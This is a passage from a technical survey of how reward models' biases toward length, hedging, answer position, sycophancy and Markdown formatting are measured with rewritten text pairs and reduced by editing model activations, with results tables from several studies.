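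Under these assumptions, the side effects change both rewrites' scores by the same amount on average, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the concept's effect. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions to show that the method can work, and do not argue that every rewriter meets them.

### Disagreements with the naive estimate

In a second test, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of length on its output. They selected film reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The naive estimate rose with this correlation, although the classifier had not changed. The two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, and the one-rewrite estimate fell slightly.

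They then applied the method to several leading reward models of 2024. The naive estimates were much larger than the two-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The most striking disagreement was over how Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B compared with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an older model whose biases, including length bias, it was designed to correct. By the two-rewrite estimate, the newer model had improved less on length than the naive comparison suggested, partly because the older model had less length bias to correct. The newer model may also have started to penalise complexity.

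Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of long-form answers to questions, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. In all eight, the longer of the original and its first rewrite scored higher, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, however, the longer one scored higher in only five cases, and the average difference was 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the model's length bias, but they suggest that the larger difference came from other changes the rewriter made. The four short originals gained 0.025 on average from being lengthened and then shortened again, though their scores should have stayed the same if the rewrites had changed only length. Several of these originals were informal, with missing capitals and irregular punctuation, and the rewriter had tidied them.

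This round trip is a useful check on any set of rewrites. A researcher can also read a sample, which is how Reber and colleagues found two other failures. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it. When asked to make neutral text negative, it produced odd phrases, such as folding clothes so that they are "annoyingly the same size". Cost is not much of an obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

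### When a longer rewrite adds information

Rewriting twice cannot cancel a side effect that occurs in only one direction. Suppose a short, untidy answer scores 3.0. The first rewrite raises the score to 4.7 by tidying the answer (1.0 point), lengthening it (0.2) and adding a new fact (0.5). If the second rewrite keeps the answer tidy but removes the fact along with the extra words, the score falls to 4.0, and the estimated effect of length is 0.7 instead of 0.2. The estimate would be correct only if the second rewrite kept the fact and scored 4.5.

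A rewrite meant to change only length can also change content. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the two-rewrite method and told GPT-4o to make each response longer but change nothing else. In their sample pair, the short version lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that prefers the longer version may be responding to these added details rather than to length.

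Asking people to judge the same pairs helps to separate these explanations. The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1 percent of the length pairs, while the human majority favoured it in only 33.7 percent. People read the same added details and usually did not think they improved the answer, so the gap is evidence of a bias even though the rewrites were imperfect. But the human judgments are also noisy. The three judges' weighted agreement rate on length was 71.9 percent, the lowest of the five concepts. Since a two-to-one vote counted as two-thirds, the judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six.

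These percentages measure something different from the average effect. A model that scores the longer version 0.01 points higher in 60 percent of pairs and 0.01 lower in the rest has an average effect of only 0.002. Bharadwaj and colleagues' result is compatible with Reber and colleagues' finding that the effect of length is often small. The two studies also used mostly different reward models.

The results also depend on the wording of the rewriting instructions. In their appendix, Bharadwaj and colleagues print the same instruction for turning a structured answer back into prose as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if they did use the flattery instruction for both, the supposedly unstructured versions may have kept their lists.

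### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Human editors can follow subtler instructions than a language model, and other people can check the result. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used human edits as the ground truth for comparing methods that estimate a concept's effect. It studied sentiment classifiers, which output probabilities for star ratings, but the question of whether an edit to the activations can predict the effect of changing the text itself also applies to reward models.

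Paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, each time changing the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each aspect of each text, and five gave the whole text a star rating. The majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit in 99 percent of cases.

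These edits let researchers compare a concept's effect on people with its effect on a model. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT-based classifier's predictions by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, which suggests that the classifier gave service too much weight.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well each method could predict the change in the classifier's output without using the edited text. The table shows errors for the BERT classifier, where lower is better. The direction error compares the directions of the predicted and actual changes across the five ratings, the size error compares only their magnitudes, and the combined error is the distance between them.

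| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Difference between group averages (naive) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Regression on the four aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Matched review from another diner | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Iterative null-space projection | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Retraining with an adversary (CausaLM) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

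The matched-review method was meant as a simple baseline. It finds a different, unedited review with the desired combination of aspect labels and uses the classifier's output for that review as the prediction. It had the lowest size error and nearly the lowest direction error.

Null-space projection predicted the direction slightly better than the matched-review method, but it did worse than random guessing at predicting the size. Its direction error also varied between models, from 0.58 for a classifier based on RoBERTa to 1.00, no better than chance, for one based on GPT-2. The matched-review method's direction error stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 on all four models tested.

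Several features of this test put null-space projection at a disadvantage. Projection can only remove a concept, so it can approximate a change from "bad food" to "food not mentioned" but not a change from "bad food" to "good food". Abraham and colleagues also ran ten rounds of projection, although classifiers could no longer detect the concept after four or five. The extra rounds may have removed unrelated information and distorted the size of the effect. The classifiers had nonlinear output layers, so equal mean activations did not guarantee equal mean outputs. LEACE did not yet exist, so the test could not show whether a smaller edit would have predicted the effects better.

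The human edits are imperfect too. In 176 cases, the same review was edited twice for the same goal, and the ratings of most of these pairs differ by at most one star. But the average effect of restaurant noise was only 0.72 stars, so a single pair is weak evidence of that effect. Some edits also changed more than the target. In one pair intended to vary only the ambience, one version says the diner "hated" the afternoon and has one star, while the other says the diner "loved" it and has five. The benchmark attributes the whole difference to ambience.

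Later studies have mostly built on the data set. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second model to imitate a classifier's response to concept changes. They used either 19,684 pairs with human edits or 74,574 pairs of matched reviews, and both versions outperformed the earlier methods. Abraham and colleagues had not let any method use the edited training texts, so part of this improvement may come from better data rather than a better method. The success of matched reviews suggests that matching could work for concepts that are hard to edit, if the data include labels for everything else that matters. *MCCE* (2024) addresses the case where such labels are missing, by leaving out one or two of the four aspects and measuring how the errors change.

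### How errors in the pairs reach the two remedies

Concept erasure and counterfactual training both often start from paired rewrites, so a flaw in the pairs can become a flaw in the corrected reward model. For erasure, the pairs determine which part of the activation to remove. For example, *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for formatting features in reward models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It compared 500 pairs of responses with and without Markdown formatting and selected features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions.

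Formatting is easy to isolate. GPT-4.1 mini produced the plain version by deleting the markup without changing the words. A program checked that no markup remained, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no loss of information. Length is harder to isolate because no similar program can check whether a longer answer adds information.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the pairs had equal quality, and orthogonal projection removed only the weight on the length trace. Now suppose each longer version also adds half a point of quality, so that the pairs differ by (0.5, 2). The projection then leaves weights of about 0.88 on quality and −0.22 on the length trace. Padding that raises the length trace by 2 lowers the reward by 0.44 points, and an addition that raises the length trace by the same amount but also adds half a point of quality leaves the reward unchanged.

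Training the model to treat the same pairs as ties would push it towards the same mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by asking people which version is better and discarding the pairs where they clearly prefer one.

### Limits of training on edited examples

Researchers in language understanding tried training on edited pairs before reward-model developers did. In counterfactually augmented data, people edit an example slightly so that its correct label changes, and the model trains on both versions. Researchers hope the model will learn to rely on what changed and ignore what stayed the same.

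Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on edited examples can backfire. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given a sentence about two children eating pizza, an editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every edit changes the verb, the numbers stay the same while the label flips, so numbers appear irrelevant to the label. Joshi and He proved that, in a simple linear model, edits covering too small a share of the relevant features can leave the trained model worse than one trained without edits.

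They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited ones, using one type of edit at a time, and compared it with training on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on edits that inserted words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9 percent with ordinary data to 79.3 percent, but on edits that changed a negation, it lowered accuracy from 69.3 to 55.0 percent. On a second data set, of yes-or-no questions, however, training on word replacements raised average accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

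The editors also often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened a shortcut already in the data, the link between negation and contradiction. On a test set where negation did not indicate a contradiction, models trained on the edited data were 49.6 percent accurate, compared with 57.5 percent for models trained on ordinary data.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman found that adding edited examples helped models on new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. Joshi and He found that edited examples had some advantage below about 2,000 training examples, but the advantage disappeared with more data. The effect also depended on the model. On text from other sources, edited data made little difference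 to BERT (60.2 percent against 59.7) and hurt the better-pretrained RoBERTa (70.0 against 73.8). More varied edits helped even when the number of examples stayed the same.

These results do not transfer directly to reward models. The edits in these studies change the correct answer, whereas labeling a short and a padded response as a tie teaches the model that the padding should not matter. Two of the problems probably carry over. A reward model trained on one kind of padding may not learn to ignore others, and if a single language model writes all the rejected versions, the reward model may learn to penalize that model's style. Huang, Liu and Bowman still considered edited examples useful for testing, where a narrow set of edits can target a specific weakness.

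### Searching for unknown biases

The tests described so far require a researcher to name the concept beforehand. Newer methods use a language model to suggest concepts, then test them with rewritten text. In one such method, which Atticus Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy developed in 2026, a language model repeatedly proposes possible biases and checks them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. Each explanation names a specific behaviour, such as restating the user's situation. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

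Requiring the reward to rise when the behaviour is added and fall when it is removed guards against a side effect that is the same in both rewrites. Suppose the behaviour adds e points to the reward, and the rewriter's tidying adds s points each time. Adding the behaviour then changes the reward by e + s, and removing it changes the reward by s − e. If s is positive, an explanation can pass both tests only if e is larger than s. A behaviour with no effect (e = 0) would pass the first test but fail the second.

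For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, 48.4 percent of the best trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35.6 percent of GPT-4o's and 21.1 percent for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. On the other two reward models, the best trained explainers reached 41.4 and 45.3 percent. Training therefore helped, even though a different language model wrote the rewrites for the evaluation. More than half of the best explainers' suggestions still failed at least one test, so plausible explanations need to be checked with rewrites.

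The method identified six potential biases from 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished language, restating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. He, Wu and colleagues later used these to create training data. Some of their examples have the same problem as the longer rewrites. They illustrate precise uncertainty by adding "80–90% confidence" to a prediction about a model's accuracy, although nothing in the prompt supports that figure. They illustrate a broader scope by adding a remark about precision and recall. A reward model that responds to either change may be responding to the new claim, and the right response depends on whether that claim is true and useful.

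Testing many suggested behaviours on ordinary responses can also miss the cases where the reward model is most wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) criticises rewriting methods that ignore the reward model being tested. Some of their rewrites make a response better or worse, so a change in score is not evidence of an error. The paper instead proposes using the reward model's own scores to guide the search towards responses whose quality has stayed the same but whose scores are wrong.

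## Experiments that erase concepts from trained reward models

Erasing a concept from a trained reward model works best when the bias changes the reward by a fixed amount, as it largely does for padding and hedging. In these cases, removing one direction from the final activation shrinks the bias and lowers accuracy on a general benchmark by about one point. The same edit fails for agreement with the user, which can be useful or harmful depending on whether the user is right. Results from editing earlier layers vary more, from modest gains to near-random accuracy.

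### An early penalty for sycophancy

An older approach left the reward model unchanged and subtracted a penalty from its score. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to tell sycophantic answers from others. They then used the corrected reward

r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

where s is the probe's output, positive for sycophantic answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose λ, they generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and made the penalty vary three-quarters as much as the reward, on average.

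The researchers asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying either "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". They measured how much more often the first remark made the feedback more positive than the second did. This gap grew when they used the original reward model, UltraRM, to select the best of up to 32 comments, and shrank when they used the corrected reward.

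Null-space projection is a special case of the penalty when the probe reads the same activation as a linear reward head. If p is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the penalty changes the head's weights from w to w − λp, and setting λ = w·p gives the projection, w − (w·p)p. If the head adds 0.2 points per unit of agreement, projection removes this bonus, while a penalty with λ = 0.5 turns it into a deduction of 0.3 points per unit. A penalty can therefore reduce sycophancy further than erasure can, but it can also reward a policy for contradicting users who are right. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with general performance to later work.

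### Length

Fein and colleagues tested difference-of-means projection on five reward models, editing the final activation just before the reward head. To find the length direction, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each grade-school mathematics problem 100 times, kept a correct solution, and had the same model rewrite it at two to three times the length. The direction p is the difference between the mean activations of the long and short versions, scaled to unit norm.

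Removing it changes the score to

w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

The edit lowers the scores of padded answers relative to concise ones when the model rewards padding (w·p > 0), and raises them when the model penalises padding (w·p < 0). A developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which bias the model has.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the correct answer outscored an incorrect answer of ordinary length, before and after the edit.

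| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The 37 points of accuracy that DeBERTa lost on verbose answers had come from its bonus for length, so the drop isn't a sign of damage. Without that bonus, the model performs at chance on verbose answers, as it already did on concise ones.

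The AllenAI model's gap between concise and verbose answers shrank from 25 points to about 6. The Skywork Llama model hardly changed, and its gain of 2.1 points on verbose answers was not statistically significant. Some gap can remain because projection equalises only the average scores.

Fein and colleagues then applied the same mathematics-based direction to the general prompts of RewardBench 2. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in DeBERTa, but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model and by 0.01 to 0.04 in the three Skywork models. Fein and colleagues regard these increases as the intended reversal of a penalty on long answers. This fits the mathematics results, but longer responses to the general prompts already scored higher before the edit. Raising their scores further is justified only if those responses were better, which can't be determined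 from a direction fitted to padded solutions.

### Hedging and stated confidence

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated directly. They argued that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged incorrect answer and then a direct incorrect one.

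Before the edit, the models scored direct answers above hedged ones almost regardless of correctness. On mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same wrong answer stated directly only 0.7 percent of the time. Removing the direction raised this to 60.2 percent. Across four question sets, hedging the correct answer had lowered the models' accuracy in scoring it above incorrect answers by 9.4 to 30.6 points. After the edit, the effect of hedging ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 3.6-point gain.

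The edit also made preferences depend more on whether the reward model could answer the question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a direct correct answer outscored its hedged version, averaged over the four question sets with equal weight.

| Reward model | Questions the model ranked correctly | Questions the model ranked incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 69.8 → 59.2 | 54.0 → 40.2 |
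| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 98.8 → 63.2 | 90.7 → 38.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 96.6 → 67.7 | 91.5 → 48.1 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 → 71.8 | 74.0 → 33.4 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 → 64.6 | 94.3 → 38.7 |

After the edit, every model tends to favour direct answers where it can identify the correct answer and hedged ones where it cannot. But the first column also shows that one kind of error became more common. By Fein and colleagues' ordering, a hedged correct answer should never outscore a direct one. Where the newer models can identify the correct answer, this now happens in roughly a third of cases, compared with about one in twenty or fewer before the edit, because the projection replaced a heavy penalty on hedging with almost no preference either way.

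On RewardBench 2, the hedging edit changed which response scored highest in 257 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of both responses from 1 to 10 without knowing which the edit favoured. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones, so the direction carried over to ordinary text, though the effect was modest.

In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues appended low, medium or high confidence labels to answers and measured whether the label a reward model scored highest predicted the model's accuracy on the question. They removed the directions for the labels at different strengths α, where α = 1 removes the component along a direction fully and α = 1.5 reverses part of it.

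| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the rank correlation in Skywork Qwen3-8B but cut it by more than 60 percent in the two Llama models, whose preferences for confidence had been more informative before removal. In the Llama models, the direction encoded real knowledge as well as a bias toward confident wording. Finding the right removal strength requires questions with known answers, so erasure here needs labelled answers as well as labels for the concept.

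### Position

Answer position takes more than one direction to represent, so for multiple-choice questions Fein and colleagues removed a set of perpendicular directions that indicate whether the chosen answer is A, B, C or D. They then moved the correct answer through the four positions and computed the standard deviation of accuracy, which would be zero if the model were equally accurate in every position.

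DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option, improved most. Its standard deviation on mathematics questions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. The newer models favoured earlier options and changed much less. On the same questions, the standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI's model and from 7.8 to 6.4 for Skywork Qwen3-8B, and stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork Llama.

The results were again mixed when the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list. On mathematics, the gap in Skywork Llama's accuracy between correct answers listed first and last fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points. On MMLU's general-knowledge questions, the smallest Skywork model's gap grew from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

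These gaps remain even though removing one direction brought a linear probe's accuracy on position close to chance in every model. One possible reason is that position does more than add a bonus to the score. If a reward model is worse at recognising the right answer when it comes late in a list, subtracting a position signal can't restore the missing information about correctness.

### Agreement with the user

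For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers that agree with a user's suggestion and answers that do not. They measured harmful agreement, which is how often a wrong suggestion leads the reward model to a wrong answer on questions it could otherwise get right. They also measured useful agreement, which is how often a correct suggestion leads the model to the right answer on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The table averages these rates across their four question sets, weighting each set equally.

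| Reward model | Harmful agreement (%) | Useful agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

Across the five models, useful agreement fell by 24 points on average and harmful agreement by less than 6. In the AllenAI model, harmful agreement on mathematics questions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent. The two kinds of agreement probably share much of one direction, as the probing study suggested, so the edit removes credit for both. The edit also does the most harm where the model lacks other evidence, because the user's suggestion may then be the best information available.

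Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlate with how closely a response resembles a given language model's writing. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others. The average absolute correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, but it reached 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the smallest Skywork reward model. They argue that erasing a single direction could not remove this effect, because it comes from several sources that vary with the prompt. Some of it may not need removing, since text typical of a capable language model may also be better.

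### The effect on general accuracy

The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after each edit. The combined edit removes the length, position, hedging and confidence directions.

| Reward model | No edit | Length | Position | Hedging | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 69.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
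| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 77.9 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

Fein and colleagues report that the length edit lowered mean accuracy from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. DeBERTa adds little to this comparison because its accuracy was close to chance before editing. Among the other four models, the length edit lowered accuracy by an average of 0.65 points and the combined edit by 1.0.

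Every edit passed a statistical test for whether the loss was smaller than 5 points. That margin is generous because the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard are also spread across 5 points, so an edit could pass and still move a reward model from first place to fifth. The individual results are more reassuring than the test, except for the AllenAI model, which lost 1.9 points.

That loss is unlikely to come from the general disturbance of removing a direction. The AllenAI model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of their variance, and removing one as a control would barely change the scores. The length direction must have contributed to correct rankings. It may have indicated quality, or it may have favoured short answers on prompts where the right answer happened to be short. A developer can distinguish these by computing accuracy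 separately for prompts where the right answer is short and for the rest.

Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the size of score differences. Removing the hedging direction raised Skywork Qwen3-8B's accuracy slightly but cut the average margin between right and wrong responses from 10.68 to 7.64 points. Anyone who uses score differences as probabilities, or sets a fixed threshold on scores, would have to recalibrate after the edit.

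### Zeroing sparse features

*SteerRM*, from Sun and colleagues, removes Markdown bias in the early layers instead. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of feature values z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each value by that feature's own direction and adds up the results:

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where c is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features, which encourages each feature to respond to something specific. The autoencoders in this study turn 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 34 to 50 are active at a time in the layers used. One of the features identified, for instance, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

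Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution wherever it is active and has no effect where it was already zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used this to correct a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They zeroed features linked to gender and tested the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

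(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession − accuracy before)

SteerRM works in three steps:

1. Run the reward model on 500 pairs of responses with and without Markdown, and average each feature over the tokens of each response.
2. Rank the features by their mean increase under Markdown divided by the standard deviation of that increase, after rescaling both, and keep the top ten across all the layers searched.
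3. When scoring a new response, set those features to zero, decode the result and pass it to the next layer.

Sun and colleagues used existing autoencoders made for Llama-3.1-8B, the language model on which their six main reward models are built. These autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in layers 0 to 9, so the researchers searched only those layers. They found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3. Because they didn't search later layers, this alone doesn't prove that formatting is encoded only in early ones.

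Replacing an activation with its decoded version introduces error even when no feature is set to zero, and this error shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Decoding alone is therefore a useful control for this method, much as removing random directions is for projection.

The next table gives RM-Bench accuracy as Easy / Normal / Hard. The last column gives results for a simpler edit that Sun and colleagues used for comparison, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each edited layer.

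| Reward model | No edit | SteerRM | Subtracting the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 / 74.9 / 47.3 | 83.9 / 74.1 / 56.5 | 20.8 / 54.0 / 81.5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 / 73.4 / 47.5 | 81.1 / 71.2 / 54.9 | 46.8 / 46.4 / 49.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 / 73.7 / 53.7 | 78.3 / 73.0 / 61.0 | 20.3 / 54.2 / 80.9 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 85.5 / 73.3 / 51.0 | 81.3 / 71.8 / 54.4 | 43.1 / 48.7 / 55.7 |
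| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B (instruct) | 90.7 / 75.8 / 43.8 | 87.1 / 75.1 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 60.9 / 52.6 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 91.9 / 73.8 / 33.9 | 86.4 / 73.6 / 44.2 | 53.9 / 48.6 / 44.4 |
| Mean | 88.1 / 74.2 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 73.1 / 53.5 | 41.7 / 52.1 / 60.8 |

SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average, lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and lowered Normal accuracy by 1.0.

### When a fall in accuracy is intended

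On the Easy split, the correct response has the richer style, so a bias towards rich style helps. Let m be the amount by which the correct response outscores the incorrect one on content, and f the bonus for style. The reward model ranks the pair correctly if

- m + f > 0 on Easy
- m > 0 on Normal
- m − f > 0 on Hard

Suppose four pairs have content margins of 3, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the style bonus is 2. The model gets all four right on Easy, three on Normal and one on Hard. If an edit removes the bonus, it gets three right on every split. The content margins are unchanged, but Easy accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent because the model got the fourth pair right only with the style bonus.

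A successful correction therefore brings Easy and Hard accuracy closer to Normal accuracy and leaves Normal accuracy unchanged. A drop in Normal accuracy indicates that the edit has damaged the reward model, because style can't help or hurt there. If Hard accuracy ends up above Easy accuracy, the edit has turned the style bonus into a penalty.

SteerRM's results are consistent with a partial correction that does little damage. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5. If Normal accuracy is the ceiling for Hard, the improvement on Hard was about 26 percent of what was possible by Karvonen and colleagues' measure. An edit that affects only Markdown couldn't close the gap completely, because RM-Bench's styles also differ in length. For example, one of the three Easy comparisons is between a detailed plain response and a concise one, neither of which contains Markdown.

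Reusing the features found in one model on the others gave both the best and the worst results. Features from the Skywork model brought URM to 72.7 / 72.6 / 67.9, which is close to ideal. URM's developers fine-tuned it from the same Skywork model, so the two probably use the features in similar ways. On Tulu-3-8B, the same features produced 54.2 / 63.4 / 62.3. Judged by Hard accuracy alone, which rose by 28 points, this would look like the method's greatest success, but Normal accuracy fell by 10 points and the style bonus became a penalty.

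Sun and colleagues also tried the method on a reward model built on Gemma. Its Hard accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8 percent, and its Normal accuracy stayed at about 68 percent. In a politeness test, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to incorrect responses lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent, and an edit against politeness raised it to 66.0 percent. The test had only 200 pairs, so the edit produced a net gain of ten pairs.

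### Why subtracting a mean difference failed

Subtracting the mean difference left the six models with overall accuracies between 47.6 and 59.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Normal accuracy fell by 22 points on average, which is real damage by the test above. In two models the edit also reversed the style bias, and they scored about 20 percent on Easy and 81 percent on Hard.

Fein and colleagues' projection also starts from a difference in means, yet it reduced accuracy only slightly. Both studies included AllenAI's instruct model, so the choice of model doesn't explain the different results. That model lost 1.9 points on RewardBench 2 after the length projection and 10.6 points on RM-Bench after the subtraction. The studies used different benchmarks and targeted different biases, but they also applied different operations.

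Sun and colleagues subtracted the same vector d from every activation at a given layer, whether or not the response contained Markdown. If both a formatted and a plain response move by d, the difference between them stays the same. Just before a linear reward head, this would have no effect on any ranking:

w·(h − d) + b = (w·h + b) − w·d

Shifting every response's representation h by the same vector d changes every score by the same amount, w·d, so accuracy would not change on either Hard or Easy. Projection subtracts (p·h)p, which is larger for responses that lie further along the direction p, so it can change rankings.

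In earlier layers, a constant shift can change rankings because the layers that follow are nonlinear. Suppose a later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and two responses of different quality have values of 1 and 3. Subtracting 4 from both gives −3 and −1. The layer turns both into 0, which removes the difference in quality even though neither response contained any formatting.

Repeating the subtraction at several layers makes this worse. Each layer of these networks adds its output to a running total, so a difference that enters early is still present later. Sun and colleagues measured the difference at every layer of the original model. If Markdown adds d in the first layer and later layers leave it unchanged, subtracting the measured difference at ten layers shifts every response by 10d, although formatted and plain responses differed by only d. Concept scrubbing avoids this error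 by fitting each layer's edit to activations that already include the previous edits.

Sun and colleagues show that zeroing sparse features, an edit that depends on the response, works much better than a constant shift applied to every response. This comparison is not enough to support their conclusion that sparse features are "a prerequisite for effective debiasing". A fairer comparison would test zeroing against a projection at the same layers, fitted one layer at a time. Fein and colleagues' results already show that a linear edit without sparse features can reduce a bias with almost no loss of accuracy.

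### Setting neurons to their medians

A third way to edit activations is to fix individual neurons at a constant value. Unlike a constant shift, this stops those neurons from contributing to differences between responses, because each neuron has the same value for every response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses this approach in a method called CIRM.

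CIRM covers five signals: length in characters, the number of paragraph breaks, the share of words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each signal, it computes the rank correlation between the signal and each neuron's activation at the last token, over 500 examples from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It selects the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest, and replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over those examples. The value of k for each signal comes from a search over settings.

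The search chose 21,500 neurons (1.7 percent) in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 1,900 (0.085 percent) in the larger FsfairX. Most neurons with strong correlations were in early layers. Because this search covered every layer, the finding supports Sun and colleagues' account of where formatting signals arise.

If complete answers tend to be longer, a neuron that responds to completeness will correlate with length, and CIRM would fix it at its median too. The theory of erasure predicts this weakness in the selection rule. CIRM also computes the correlation across prompts, so some chosen neurons may reflect which prompts tend to get long answers.

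The study compared CIRM with a length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character, and locally weighted regression, the smooth-curve correction that Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested within prompts. These two corrections use only the text's length and the reward. All three methods leave the reward model's weights unchanged.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
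|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, no edit | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
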